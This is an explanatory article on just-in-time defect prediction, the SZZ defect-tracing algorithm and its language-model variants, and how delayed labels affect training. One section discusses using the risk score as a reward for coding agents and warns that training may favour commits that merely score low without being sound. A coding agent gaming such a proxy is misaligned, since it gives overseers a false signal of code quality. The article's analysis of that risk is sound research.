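# Just-in-time defect prediction as an immediate surrogate for delayed defect labels

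## Why defect labels arrive late and what a surrogate must do

Just-in-time (JIT) defect prediction estimates how likely a commit, a recorded set of changes to a code base, is to introduce a defect. It does this when the developer submits the commit. A statistical model learns from past commits, some of which turned out to have introduced defects, and gives each new commit a risk score. In *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, Bludau and Pretschner (2022) say the purpose is to direct review and testing to the riskiest changes. They add that industry made little use of the technique at the time because prediction quality varied.

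The score is available on the day a commit is submitted, but developers often learn whether the commit introduced a defect only months later, and for some commits they never find out. The score could therefore also serve as a surrogate, a quantity people use in place of an outcome they cannot yet observe. Training a program to write code with fewer defects needs such a surrogate, because each piece of code must be judged soon after the program writes it.

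### One commit from submission to fix

Suppose that on April 2 a developer rewrites the function that calculates invoice due dates, and the new code gives the wrong date for any invoice issued on the 31st. The developer submits the commit with a message and a note on how to test it. The team can see the changed lines, the message, the author's history and the state of the whole project, but it has no evidence yet about how the code behaves in use.

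The next step is review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Meta, where a change submitted for review is called a "diff". Reviewers comment, the author sends revisions, and the exchange ends when the diff lands in the code base or the author abandons it. The reviewer of the invoice commit asks for a clearer variable name and accepts the change. The automated tests pass because none of them uses a date on the 31st. On April 4 the team merges the commit and releases it to a small share of its servers first, while engineers watch the logs. They see nothing unusual, because a wrong date does not crash anything.

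A faulty line committed in April fails only on the 31st of a month, so it does no harm until May 31. A customer complains on June 12, and a developer repairs the function on June 16. Only after this bug-fixing commit can researchers trace the defect back to the April commit, usually with the SZZ algorithm, which finds the commits that last changed the repaired lines. The April commit gets its defect-inducing label 75 days after submission.

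A 75-day delay is not unusual. Cabral and colleagues, quoted in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023), found delays from one day to more than 11 years, with medians mostly near or below 90 days. Researchers call this label delay "verification latency". Security defects can be especially slow to surface. They may stay in the code until testing, a review or a vulnerability report exposes them, according to *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026).

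No event confirms that a commit is clean, so researchers set a waiting time, after which a commit with no known defect counts as clean. *IRJIT* (2022), which presents a simple predictor based on information retrieval, lists three times when a label can arrive: before the waiting time ends, if someone finds a defect; when it ends, if nobody has; or later, if someone finds a defect in a commit already labeled clean. With a waiting time of 60 days, the invoice commit would have entered the training data as clean on June 1 and been relabeled as defective on June 16. With 90 days, it would have been labeled only once, as defective.

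### Defects, failed tests, reverts and incidents

People call a commit "bad" for different reasons. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) uses "defect" to mean a static fault in the source code. The fault is there whether or not anyone has run into it, as the invoice error was throughout April. A failed test means that a program run did not give the result the test's author expected. Test results usually arrive within minutes, but the test itself may be wrong, and a pass covers only the cases tested.

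A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one, often because of a defect. A team may also revert sound code because plans changed, or fix a defect without reverting anything, as in the invoice case. A production incident is a disruption of the running service. Meta (2025), in *The state of the research*, describes a Diff Risk Score that predicts production incidents but not other defects. Incidents also have causes outside the code, such as configuration changes, which account for another large share of incidents at Meta.

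The share of commits counted as positive depends heavily on which event is being predicted. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 11 open-source Apache projects, in which 22,740 of 78,206 commits (29.1%) are labelled defect-inducing. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of production commits at Amazon's streaming service lead to a formally investigated incident. The projects also differ, so the distinction between a defect and an incident may not account for the whole gap.

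A group of commits can look moderately better by one outcome and far better by another. Adams and colleagues report that diffs that went through Meta's automated review had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Meta had picked those diffs for their low risk, so the figures do not measure the effect of automated review on quality.

### The notation, and where the score came from

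Let X stand for everything visible when a commit arrives. Let Y be 1 if the commit introduced a defect that a later commit had to fix, and 0 otherwise. The risk score s(X) is the model's estimate of the probability that Y is 1:

s(X) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X)

If the score is well calibrated, about one in five commits with s(X) = 0.2 will prove to be defect-inducing. Y gives every defect the same weight, whether it misaligns a button or loses a payment. Kamei and colleagues make the same simplification. The model is trained on the recorded label, which may be late or wrong, rather than on Y itself.

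X has to include more than the changed lines. Hesamolhokama and colleagues give the example of a commit that moves a file named Config.java from one package to another without altering its contents. The commit looks harmless from its own lines, but another file, which it does not touch, still refers to the old location. The project therefore no longer compiles, which a build would reveal in minutes. Their formal definition sets the label to 1 when some file that the commit produces is defective. This fits their example badly because the moved file is intact. The definition in words avoids this problem because it bases the label on whether the commit introduced a defect that needs a fix.

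Earlier defect prediction worked on whole files or modules, usually before a release. Kamei and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an example in which a manager, Alice, uses a model that flags a file as fault-prone a year after her developer Bob modified it. She does not know whose change introduced the defect. Even if she assigns the file to Bob, he has to recall what he was thinking a year ago. A warning when he submitted the change would have reached him while he still remembered the design.

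In 2000, Audris Mockus and Weiss predicted the risk of changes to the software of the 5ESS telephone switch at Bell Labs. They scored maintenance requests, each of which could include many individual changes, by measures such as the number of subsystems and files touched and the number of lines added. In 2005, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published the SZZ tracing algorithm, named after their initials, and found that changes made on Fridays were more likely to introduce defects. Kim and colleagues then classified individual changes using the words in log messages and the identifiers in the code.

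Kamei, Mockus and colleagues gave the field its standard form with a study of more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a change would introduce a defect, based on 14 metrics such as lines added, files touched and the author's past commits. The model classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of the defect-inducing ones. Of the changes it flagged, 34% were defect-inducing.

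For the open-source projects in the study, this amounts to 9.4 changes per working day, of which the model flags 3.4, and 1.3 of those actually introduce defects. The evaluation split the data at random, so some models were trained on commits made after the ones they were tested on. Hesamolhokama and colleagues warn that such splits tend to inflate measured performance, so the real performance was probably somewhat lower.

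### Reward and policy

A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that receives a task and edits the code itself. Its policy assigns a probability to every commit the agent might produce, given a task and the state of the project. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the policy to make attempts with above-average scores more probable.

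That number is the reward. Training searches for a policy that maximizes expected reward, and anything the reward leaves out does not affect the search. Test results are a convenient reward because a machine can produce them within minutes, but the invoice commit would have received the maximum reward from its tests. A reward that counted defects directly would be −Y, which is 0 for a clean commit and −1 for a defect-inducing one, so an agent that maximized it would introduce as few defects as it could.

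The trouble with −Y is that its labels arrive late. On any given day they cover mainly old commits, and there are hardly any for the most recent work, which best reflects the current agent. Many training attempts will never have a label, because an agent may try one task dozens of times in an isolated test environment and the team can merge at most one of the results. Customers will never use the others, so they will never find the errors in them.

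Even when a label arrives, it may be unclear which commit caused the defect. Two commits may each be harmless alone but faulty together, and the lines that a fix repairs are not always the lines that caused the problem. The label may also be out of date. If training updates the policy once a day, a label that takes 75 days applies to a version of the agent 75 updates old. Training methods can reweight old attempts by how probable they are under the current policy, but as the old and new policies diverge, a handful of attempts dominate the estimate.

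The simplest remedy is to put the estimate where the unknown outcome should be:

reward = −s(X)

An attempt with a risk score of 0.30 immediately earns a reward of −0.30. Another attempt at the same task with a score of 0.10 earns −0.10, so training makes solutions like the second more likely. A team would also have to reward completing the task, because an agent that changes nothing introduces no defects. The risk score is then a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training optimizes in place of the outcome that matters. It is a valid surrogate only if policy changes that lower s(X) also lower the rate of defects.

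### Ranking, merging and training

Ranking commits well for inspection does not show that a score meets that condition. Ranking is the least demanding use of a score, because only the order matters and a person looks at the code before acting on the score.

Even so, the order in which changes are inspected has to suit the purpose. Kamei and colleagues estimated how many defect-inducing changes a team could find with 20% of the effort of inspecting everything, measuring effort in modified lines. If the team inspected changes in order of predicted probability, it would find 5% of the defect-inducing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, which is worse than picking at random. This is because large changes tend to be risky, so they come early in the order and use up the budget. If the team used a model that predicted defects per modified line, it would find 35% on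 average.

A score that decides which commits may merge without review must meet a higher standard than one that only ranks them, because a commit with a wrongly low score can reach users without anyone having read it. The team needs to know how much harm remains below its chosen cut-off, and a ranking alone doesn't provide that. Meta uses a risk percentile as its cut-off and varies it by author. According to Adams and colleagues, a human-written diff qualifies for automated review by default only if its risk is among the lowest 5%. For changes by an AI tool with a good safety record, the limit is the lowest 50%. Incidents reveal some of the score's mistakes, and Meta can respond by pausing the automation for the source of the changes that caused them. Kurup and colleagues' system only flags risky commits, and engineers decide about deployment.

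Using the predictor's score to train the policy that writes the commits changes the commits themselves. A ranking does not change them, and a merge rule mostly does not, although developers can learn what gets past it. Each training update pushes the policy toward whatever earns a low risk score. That may be sounder code, or it may be some feature that accompanied sound code in the past, when people wrote the commits and nobody was optimizing the score. The predictor would have to stay accurate on commits unlike any it learned from, after thousands of updates that favor commits whose risk it underestimates.

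The predictor's errors also do more damage when it trains a policy than when it guides a reviewer. In the open-source projects studied by Kamei and colleagues, about three of every five flagged changes were clean. A reviewer loses a few minutes on each of these, but a policy trained on the same wrong predictions learns to avoid whatever those clean changes had in common.

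## How SZZ decides which commit introduced a defect

When the developer repaired the invoice function on June 16, nothing in the project recorded that the April commit had caused the error. SZZ supplies that link by working backwards from the fix through the project's history. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) lists 15 public datasets for defect prediction. Three of them label individual commits, all using SZZ. A model trained on such data therefore learns to predict which commits SZZ will label as introducing a defect.

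### From a fix back to its origin

SZZ first looks for bug-fixing commits. Most projects keep an issue tracker, a database in which users and developers file bug reports and feature requests under numbers. The original method searches each commit message for a number and looks for an issue with the same number. Because a number in a message can mean anything, the method then makes four checks:

- Someone resolved the issue as fixed at some point.
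- The commit's author was the person assigned to the issue.
- The commit message contains the issue's title or description.
- The issue has one of the changed files as an attachment.

SZZ links a commit to an issue if the match passes two checks, or just one if the commit message also contains a word such as "bug" or "fix" or if the number in it plainly refers to an issue. In some datasets, fixes are identified only by keywords in the commit messages, without the issue tracker.

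Next, SZZ compares the code before and after the fix and collects the lines that the fix deleted or modified. It assumes that these lines contained the defect.

SZZ then traces each of these lines to the commit that last changed it. Git, the version control system that most projects use, has a command for this, `git blame`, which lists the last commit to change each line of a file. If a fix changes five lines, SZZ can trace them to five different commits, all of which become candidates.

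Finally, SZZ discards candidates made after someone reported the bug, because a commit cannot have introduced a defect that users had already seen. The original method still keeps a late candidate if it was itself a bug-fixing commit, since it may have been a failed first attempt at the repair, or if it introduced some other defect.

### The invoice defect, traced twice

Suppose that the invoice function counts the payment period from a variable called `start_day`, and that one line sets this variable. The line has had three versions:

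| Date of commit | The line after the commit |
|---|---|
| February 3 | `start_day=issue_day` |
| April 2 | `start_day=min(issue_day,30)` |
| June 16 | `start_day=issue_day` |

The April version of the line replaces any day above 30 with 30, so an invoice issued on the 31st falls due a day early. The customer's complaint of June 12 is recorded as issue 418, and the developer writes "Fix #418" in the June commit message. SZZ finds the issue and accepts the commit as a fix. `git blame` shows that the April 2 commit last changed the line that the fix replaced. Because that commit predates the June 12 complaint, it passes the date check, and SZZ correctly labels it defect-inducing.

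Suppose that on May 8 a colleague runs a formatting tool over the whole file, and the line becomes `start_day = min(issue_day, 30)`. Only the spaces are new, so the program behaves as before. But `git blame` now lists the May commit as the last to change the line. The date check does not rule that commit out, because May 8 is before June 12. SZZ therefore labels the harmless formatting commit as defect-inducing, while the April commit, which introduced the defect, keeps its clean label.

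If the colleague had run the tool on June 14, the formatting commit would have come after the bug report, so SZZ would have discarded it and had no candidates left. The April commit would still count as clean.

### What the variants repair

Researchers have proposed many variants of SZZ since 2005, mostly to avoid false candidates like the May 8 commit. Kim and colleagues published AG-SZZ in 2006. It ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting, both in the fix and in the history. It also replaces the simple lookup with an annotation graph, which records how each line moves and changes between versions. In the invoice history, AG-SZZ would skip the May commit and reach the April one.

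AG-SZZ can still stop at a commit that changed no source code, such as a merge of one branch into another or a commit that only alters a file's permissions. MA-SZZ, by da Costa and colleagues, links each of these "meta-changes" to the change before it, so that the trace continues to a commit that changed the code.

Refactoring causes the same problem but is harder to detect. It changes the structure of code but not its behavior, for instance by renaming `start_day` to `first_day` throughout the file. The text of the line changes, so a filter for spaces and comments does not catch it. RA-SZZ, by Neto and colleagues, detects refactorings and skips them, using separate tools that work only for Java.

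L-SZZ and R-SZZ, both by Davies and colleagues, select one commit when SZZ traces a fix to several candidates. Suppose the June fix also corrected a log message from the February 3 commit that added the whole file. SZZ would then return both the February and April commits. L-SZZ keeps the candidate that changed the most lines, probably the February commit, while R-SZZ keeps the most recent, the April commit. Both rules are guesses about where defects come from, and each misses at least one responsible commit when two commits caused the defect together.

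According to Herbold and colleagues, the public datasets that used SZZ all used a basic version without these improvements, one that does not even ignore changes in spacing.

### How often SZZ names the right commit

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller did not measure how often their algorithm was right. The researchers who proposed variants mostly checked small samples by hand, in projects they had not worked on. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, relied on developers' commit messages instead. When some developers fix a bug, they identify the commit that introduced it, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d".

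Rosa and colleagues searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for such messages. Automatic filters left 3,585, and two people read each of these. If either reader doubted that the message described a real fix and clearly named the responsible commit, they dropped it. This left 1,930 fixes, of which 1,115 were in the eight programming languages that the test covered. Each variant received the bug-fixing commits and had to find the commits that the developers had named. Two measures describe the result:

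precision = correct commits named by SZZ / all commits named by SZZ

recall = correct commits named by SZZ / all correct commits

The Linux kernel allows the same test on a larger scale. Since October 2013, its developers have marked fixes with a "Fixes:" line containing the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug, and reviewers see this line along with the code. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, collected 76,046 such fixes and ran six versions of SZZ on them. They also examined a random sample of 383 fixes and judged that the named commit was clearly the cause in about four out of five. They could not tell for 7% because they did not know the kernel well enough.

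| Variant | Precision, Rosa and colleagues | Recall, Rosa and colleagues | Precision, Linux | Recall, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 39% | 69% | 42% | 58% |
| AG-SZZ | 45% | 60% | 42% | 56% |
| MA-SZZ | 36% | 64% | 40% | 55% |
| L-SZZ | 52% | 45% | 57% | 43% |
| R-SZZ | 66% | 57% | 59% | 45% |

The original SZZ finds more of the defect-inducing commits than any variant in the table, but more than half of the commits it flags are wrong. R-SZZ has the best precision in both tests, partly because 96% of the Linux fixes have a single defect-inducing commit, so a method that returns only one commit avoids many false positives. Small differences between the two tests mean little, because Rosa and colleagues pooled all the commits while Lyu and colleagues averaged over fixes.

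Rosa and colleagues' figures leave out the date check because only 129 of the 1,115 fixes mentioned an issue. On those 129, the date check raised the precision of R-SZZ from 64% to 67%. A version of RA-SZZ with a better refactoring detector reached only 35% precision and 45% recall, though it was tested on only 80 Java fixes. This result surprised Rosa and colleagues because the method does so much to remove false candidates.

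Both tests may make SZZ look more accurate than it is. Developers name the commit that introduced a defect when they know it, and some of them presumably found it with `git blame`, the same command that SZZ uses. When a defect's origin is hard to trace, developers are less likely to name a commit, so the defect is less likely to be in the data.

### Where the trace leads nowhere, or to the wrong place

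On the Linux fixes, the original SZZ found every defect-inducing commit in 58% of cases and some of them in another 1%. The largest group of failures, 17.5% of all fixes, are fixes that only add lines. For example, a developer may have used a variable without checking that it holds a value, and the fix adds the check above the faulty line without changing that line. SZZ has no deleted or modified line to trace, so it returns nothing. Researchers call these "ghost commits". They are less common in Apache projects, where an earlier study by Rezk and colleagues, which Lyu and colleagues cite, found a median of 7.6%.

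A fix can also repair the defect with added lines while changing some unrelated ones. SZZ then returns a wrong answer instead of none. Rosa and colleagues found such a case when they read the 311 fixes on which every variant had failed. A developer had simplified a chain of conditions and dropped an "else" branch by mistake. The fix restored the branch and deleted two unrelated lines, which SZZ traced. One proposed remedy is to trace all the lines in the block around an addition, which finds more of the commits that introduced defects but also returns more false candidates.

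Sometimes the defect-inducing commit never touched the code that later needed repair. In one Linux case, a developer changed a constant used in several files. Each file then needed a unit conversion, but the developer forgot to add it to one of them. The later fix added the missing conversion to that file, whose history does not contain the defect-inducing commit. More than 13% of the defect-inducing commits in the Linux data share no files with the commit that fixed them.

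In other cases the right commit is in the line's history, but further back than the most recent change. Lyu and colleagues repeated `git blame` until it reached the line's first version and kept every commit along the way. This recovered the right commit for 3,115 fixes, 4% of the total. It also produces more false candidates, since those histories contain almost four commits on average and usually only one of them introduced the defect.

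Some defects do not come from any commit in the project. Suppose the invoice program gets public holidays from an outside service, and the service changes its date format. The developer edits the line that reads the dates, and SZZ traces this line to a commit that was correct when its author wrote it. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues call such bugs "extrinsic". Herbold and colleagues treat them as requests for improvement rather than bugs, but an issue tracker may well list them as bugs, and SZZ will always select a commit if the fix modified a line.

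SZZ flags too many commits even when extrinsic bugs are excluded. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues manually checked 86 bugs with an internal cause in two projects. Herbold and colleagues report that SZZ found about 70% of the right commits in that study, but only 24% of the commits it flagged were right. The study used a strict standard, under which a commit was right only if it was the first to contribute to the bug.

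Developers also mix fixes with other edits. While repairing a function, they may tidy a neighboring one or update a test, and SZZ traces all the modified lines. Mills and colleagues checked bug-fixing commits by hand and found that about 64% of the changes to files were not part of the fix. Nearly half of these unrelated changes only added code, which SZZ cannot trace and so ignores. Another 31% changed tests, and refactorings and comments made up about 9% each. Herbold and colleagues estimate from this that about a third of the files in bug-fixing commits are still counted as defective by mistake.

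### Fixes that did not fix a bug

In the tests on GitHub projects and the Linux kernel, SZZ started from commits that developers had described as bug fixes. When SZZ is used to build a training set, it also has to find the fixes. Herbold and colleagues examined how well it does this in 38 Apache Java projects.

SZZ links commits to issues. In the median project, it found 85% of the correct links and added wrong links equal in number to 12% of the correct ones. Small habits within a project can make the links far less accurate. In one project, developers rarely assigned issues to anyone, so the check on the commit's author kept failing and SZZ found only 19% of the links. In another, developers referred to code reviews by number, and SZZ mistook those numbers for issue numbers, producing over four wrong links for every correct one. A developer on the Nutch project once created issue number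 1 as a test, so SZZ would treat any of that developer's commits with a "1" in the message as a possible bug fix.

A larger problem was that many issues were mislabeled as bugs. Two researchers independently read all 11,295 issues that the projects had filed as bugs and linked to commits, and they settled disagreements with a third researcher. When in doubt, they left the issue as a bug. In the median project, 42% of these issues did not describe bugs. Most were requests for improvements, and the rest concerned documentation, tests or other matters. Herzig and colleagues had earlier found that about 33% were mislabeled in a different set of projects. The category hardly matters to the people running a project, since they have to do the work either way, but it determines whether SZZ counts a commit as a fix.

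Together, wrong links and wrong categories meant that SZZ found only 87 of every 100 true bug-fixing commits in the median project and added 81 that were not bug fixes. About half of the commits it starts from are therefore not real fixes, and each of these leads it to label an earlier commit as defect-inducing without good reason.

Herbold and colleagues also measured how much the different repairs to SZZ help. They compared SZZ with a corrected procedure that uses the checked issues and ignores refactorings, comments, spacing and test code. Using the checked issues with the old tracing method produced 12% more defect-inducing commits than the corrected procedure, while using the improved tracing with the projects' own issue categories produced 70% more. Most of the excess in these projects therefore came from issues filed in the wrong category, which better tracing could do little to fix.

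The comparison is limited because nobody knows the true defect-inducing commits for all these projects. But Herbold and colleagues found 20 fixes whose messages named the issue that had caused the bug. The corrected procedure traced 16 of them to the right commit and four to a later one.

No study has measured the whole process from issue to label against the developers' own knowledge, but the separate results allow a rough guess. If half of the supposed fixes are real, and 39% to 66% of the commits SZZ names for real fixes are correct, then between a fifth and a third of its defect-inducing labels point to the right commit. This assumes that rates from different projects can be combined and that false fixes lead to as many candidates as real ones. It also ignores commits that SZZ names for the wrong reason but that did introduce some other defect.

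The choice of procedure also affects how common defect-inducing commits appear to be. With the corrected procedure, 5.2% of commits in the median project were defect-inducing, compared with 29.1% in the Apache data of Hesamolhokama and colleagues. The figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different projects and labeling rules, but a predictor trained on the Apache data would give much higher risk scores than one trained on the corrected labels.

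### Tracing with language models

A person tracing a bug to its origin would read the commit message, work out what had gone wrong and look for the change responsible. Large language models can do some of this reasoning, which SZZ's rules don't include. In an early attempt in 2023, Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the commit message and changed functions from fixes that SZZ had failed on and asked which line was at fault. Recall was 62% and precision was 28% when the faulty line was in one of those functions and a single `git blame` on it would lead to the right commit. Recall was 8% when the cause lay in another file. The researchers already knew which kind of failure each case was, which nobody would know in practice.

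*LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to find the commit that introduced a bug. The model first reads the fix and its commit message, summarizes the cause of the bug and discards unrelated files. It is then given the code with and without the bug and must tell which is which. If it succeeds, it chooses the bug-introducing commit from a list of candidates. If it fails, it only ranks the suspicious lines, and `git blame` traces them to the commits that last changed them.

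For example, one Linux fix corrected code that went through a list in a way that was unsafe if another part of the program changed the list at the same time. The fix modified three lines. The model classified one of them, a declaration, as irrelevant, and tracing the other two gave two candidate commits. One had only changed what the program printed, so the model correctly selected the other.

Tang and colleagues tested their method on three datasets with labels from developers. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number and is high only when both are:

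F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LLM4SZZ's F1 was 6.9% to 16.0% higher than that of the earlier methods. It can also trace unmodified lines near a fix, so it can handle fixes that only add code.

Methods published in 2026 give the model more freedom. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that chooses what to look at next. AgenticSZZ, by Shi and colleagues, guides an agent with a graph of the project's history. Risse and Böhme published SZZ-Agent and a simpler version, Simple-SZZ-Agent, which gives the model a folder of earlier changes to the repaired files and lets it choose the one that introduced the defect.

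In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with an even simpler one. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a copy of the project and the fix, and asked it to find the commit that introduced the bug, without telling it how to search. They used 79 Java fixes from the collection of Rosa and colleagues. The original messages of these fixes identify the commit that introduced the bug, so Kondo and colleagues removed the commit identifiers. They also found and removed subtler clues in 32 messages, such as a description of that commit's change or an apology from its author. All the model-based methods used Claude Sonnet 5 and ran three times on each fix.

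| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per fix | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-SZZ | 53.6% | 46.8% | 50.0% | not given | none |
| LLM4SZZ | 62.2% | 59.1% | 60.6% | 52 | $0.09 |
| SZZ-Agent | 65.5% | 61.6% | 63.5% | 113 | $0.45 |
| AgentSZZ | 73.5% | 64.1% | 68.5% | 33 | $0.14 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 81 | $0.27 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 50 | $0.17 |

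R-SZZ was the best of the rule-based methods. Kondo and colleagues left AgenticSZZ out of the comparison because of its cost, after it hit resource limits on two of the first three fixes under a budget of $5 per run. It was right in four of the five runs it completed.

Only 1% of the Git commands run by the agent without instructions were `git blame`. In most runs it first read through the list of earlier commits, picked those whose messages seemed relevant and then looked at their code. This helps when `git blame` does not lead to the commit that caused the defect. In 11 of the 15 cases that Claude Code solved and LLM4SZZ did not, the right commit was not among the candidates that LLM4SZZ had collected with `git blame`, so the model could not have chosen it. The commit messages were useful but not essential. When Kondo and colleagues deleted them all, F1 fell only to 75.1%, which was not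 a statistically significant drop, and the cost rose by a fifth.

In 22 of the 79 cases, at least one run of Claude Code disagreed with the developer's label. Kondo and colleagues investigated these and concluded that the agent was wrong in six and the label was wrong in seven. In one of the seven, the developer had blamed a change to a program's iPhone version for a bug in its Android version. The other nine had no single right answer. In four of them, one commit had added code with a hidden flaw, and a later commit exposed the flaw by changing how the program used that code. Tests passed just before the later commit and failed just after it. Either commit could be said to have introduced the defect, but a label that marks only one doesn't show this.

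After correcting four labels and removing 12 unclear cases, Kondo and colleagues scored the saved answers again. Claude Code reached an F1 of 93.8%, and Simple-SZZ-Agent came next with 82.6%. These figures probably favor Claude Code, because the researchers thoroughly reviewed only the labels it disagreed with. Where it agreed with the developer, they checked the named commit but did not look for others. The model may also have seen some of these public projects during its training. The 77.1% on the original labels is the safer figure, but it still comes from only 79 fixes in one programming language.

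Cost is not a major obstacle. At 17 cents each, tracing all 76,046 Linux fixes would cost roughly $13,000, although the kernel's long history might make each search more expensive. These tests have not yet covered how language models handle the first step of SZZ, identifying bug fixes, because every comparison began with commits that developers had called bug fixes. In projects like the ones that Herbold and colleagues examined, where about half of the supposed fixes are something else, even a perfect tracer would spend about half its effort on commits that fixed no bug.

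## How late labels enter training

SZZ cannot start until someone has fixed the defect, so even a perfect version would deliver labels late. A commit submitted today gets its risk score immediately, but the score comes from a model trained on older commits, whose labels were subject to this delay.

### Measured delays and the waiting time

The delay figures given earlier come from *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2019), which studied ten open-source projects on GitHub. The delays ranged from one day to over 11 years, with medians mostly near or below 90 days. Such measurements leave out every defect that nobody had found when the researchers collected the data. A commit made a month before the collection can show a delay of at most a month, so the true delays are probably longer.

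A commit counts as clean if no fix has been traced to it when the waiting time ends, so every defect fixed later produces a wrong label, at least for a while.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 commits at about the same time and 200 of them introduce a defect. The median delay and the waiting time are both 90 days, and SZZ itself makes no mistakes. By day 90, developers have found 100 of the 200 defects. The other 100 defect-inducing commits enter the training data as clean, along with the 800 commits that really are clean, so 100 of the 900 clean labels (11%) are wrong. The defect rate in the training data is also too low, at 10% instead of 20%.

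A longer wait reduces the error. The table assumes that developers find half of the remaining defects in every 90 days.

| Waiting time | Defects found | Commits labeled clean | Wrong clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 41 | 959 | 159 (17%) |
| 90 days | 100 | 900 | 100 (11%) |
| 180 days | 150 | 850 | 50 (6%) |
| 270 days | 175 | 825 | 25 (3%) |

Waiting 270 days instead of 90 removes three-quarters of the wrong labels, but the newest clean example is then nine months old. Real projects probably gain less from waiting, because some defects take years to surface. Cabral and colleagues, quoted in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, call 90 days a good trade-off between correct labels and an up-to-date model.

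The waiting time also skews the newest training data toward defect-inducing commits. A commit can be labeled defect-inducing within a day, but it is labeled clean only after 90 days. If the team starts a new module in May, the data available at the end of June contain the module's known defect-inducing commits and none of its clean ones. A model trained on them could wrongly predict that nearly every change to the module is risky.

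### How predictors age

Old training data can make a predictor less accurate because defects do not always look the same. McIntosh and Kamei tested this on OpenStack, a cloud platform, and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. According to *IRJIT*, they found that predictors typically lose predictive power after one year and need more recent data. Cabral and colleagues add that the metrics that best indicated a defect-inducing commit varied over time.

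Researchers call such changes "concept drift". One form is a change in how a commit's features relate to its risk, for example when a team switches from working on the user interface to working on the business logic. Another is a change in the share of commits that induce defects, perhaps after a large refactoring. A move from human to agent authors could cause both.

McIntosh and Kamei recommended retraining on a sliding window that holds only recent commits, but their study treated labels as available immediately. With a 90-day waiting time, the latest three months of clean examples are between three and six months old. If the team changes how it works in April, the first clean examples from after the change arrive in July. Cabral and Minku (2022), in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, warn that late labels may make concept drift harder to handle. They report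 that their own method, designed for these conditions, gave significantly more stable performance in all ten GitHub projects they tested.

A sliding window also has the drawback of discarding old examples of defects. In a project where 5% of commits induce defects, a window of 300 commits contains only about 15 such commits, too few to show the many ways a commit can introduce a defect.

### Training as the labels arrive

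Online training avoids the window by updating the model whenever a new label arrives. Cabral and colleagues combined the votes of several Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as examples come in.

Such a model normally processes each example once. If it trains on a commit labeled clean and a later fix is traced back to that commit, the correction comes as a second example with the opposite label, after the first has already influenced the model.

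Online training also has to deal with the shortage of defect-inducing commits. If they make up 20% of the total, a model that calls nearly everything clean is right about 80% of the time. Cabral and colleagues therefore measured performance by the g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of defect-inducing commits caught × share of clean commits cleared)

A model that clears every clean commit but catches only 1% of the defect-inducing ones has a g-mean of 0.1.

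The usual remedy is resampling, which means training more often on the rarer kind of example or less often on the common kind. Earlier studies fixed the resampling rate in advance, and a fixed rate becomes wrong when the share of defect-inducing commits changes. Online methods can keep a running estimate of that share:

new estimate = θ × old estimate + (1 − θ) × latest label

The latest label is 1 for a defect-inducing commit and 0 for a clean one, and θ is a number slightly below 1. With θ = 0.99 and an old estimate of 20%, a defect-inducing example raises the estimate to 20.8% and a clean one lowers it to 19.8%. With a smaller θ, the estimate follows changes faster but varies more by chance.

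The estimate then sets the resampling rate. In the oversampling method that Cabral and colleagues tested, each tree trains on a defect-inducing example a random number of times, which on average equals the clean share divided by the defect-inducing share. If 20% of examples are defect-inducing, the average is four times, and if 10% are, it is nine. The repetition also gives a late correction more weight than the earlier, wrong clean label. The undersampling method instead skips most of the clean examples.

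In the worst case, existing predictors had g-means 97.2% lower than those of methods that adapt to the changing share of defective commits, so a predictor can become almost useless if its resampling rate no longer fits the project. The adaptive methods still tended to either miss defects or flag too many clean commits. Cabral and colleagues' method, Oversampling Rate Boosting, reduced the gap between the success rates on defective and clean commits by up to 64% and kept the g-mean among the best.

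The running estimate uses the labels that have arrived, so it largely describes the project as it was months ago, and better resampling cannot remove this delay.

### Testing a predictor in the order of events

A random split between training and test commits, like the one Kamei and colleagues used, lets the model train on information from the future. In the invoice project, the April 2 commit might be in the test set while later commits to the same file are in the training set. The model could then learn from their defects that the file is prone to errors, which nobody could have known on April 2.

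Hesamolhokama and colleagues compared random splits with two procedures that keep commits in chronological order. In the block procedure, they trained a model once on earlier commits and tested it on later ones. In the online procedure, the model scored commits one at a time, and they retrained it as labels became available.

The table gives averages over 11 Apache projects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for finding defect-inducing commits and finding clean ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defect-inducing commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

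| Predictor | Macro-F1, online | Macro-F1, block | Macro-F1, random | AUC, online | AUC, block | AUC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.655 | 0.716 | 0.706 | 0.754 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.747 | 0.810 |
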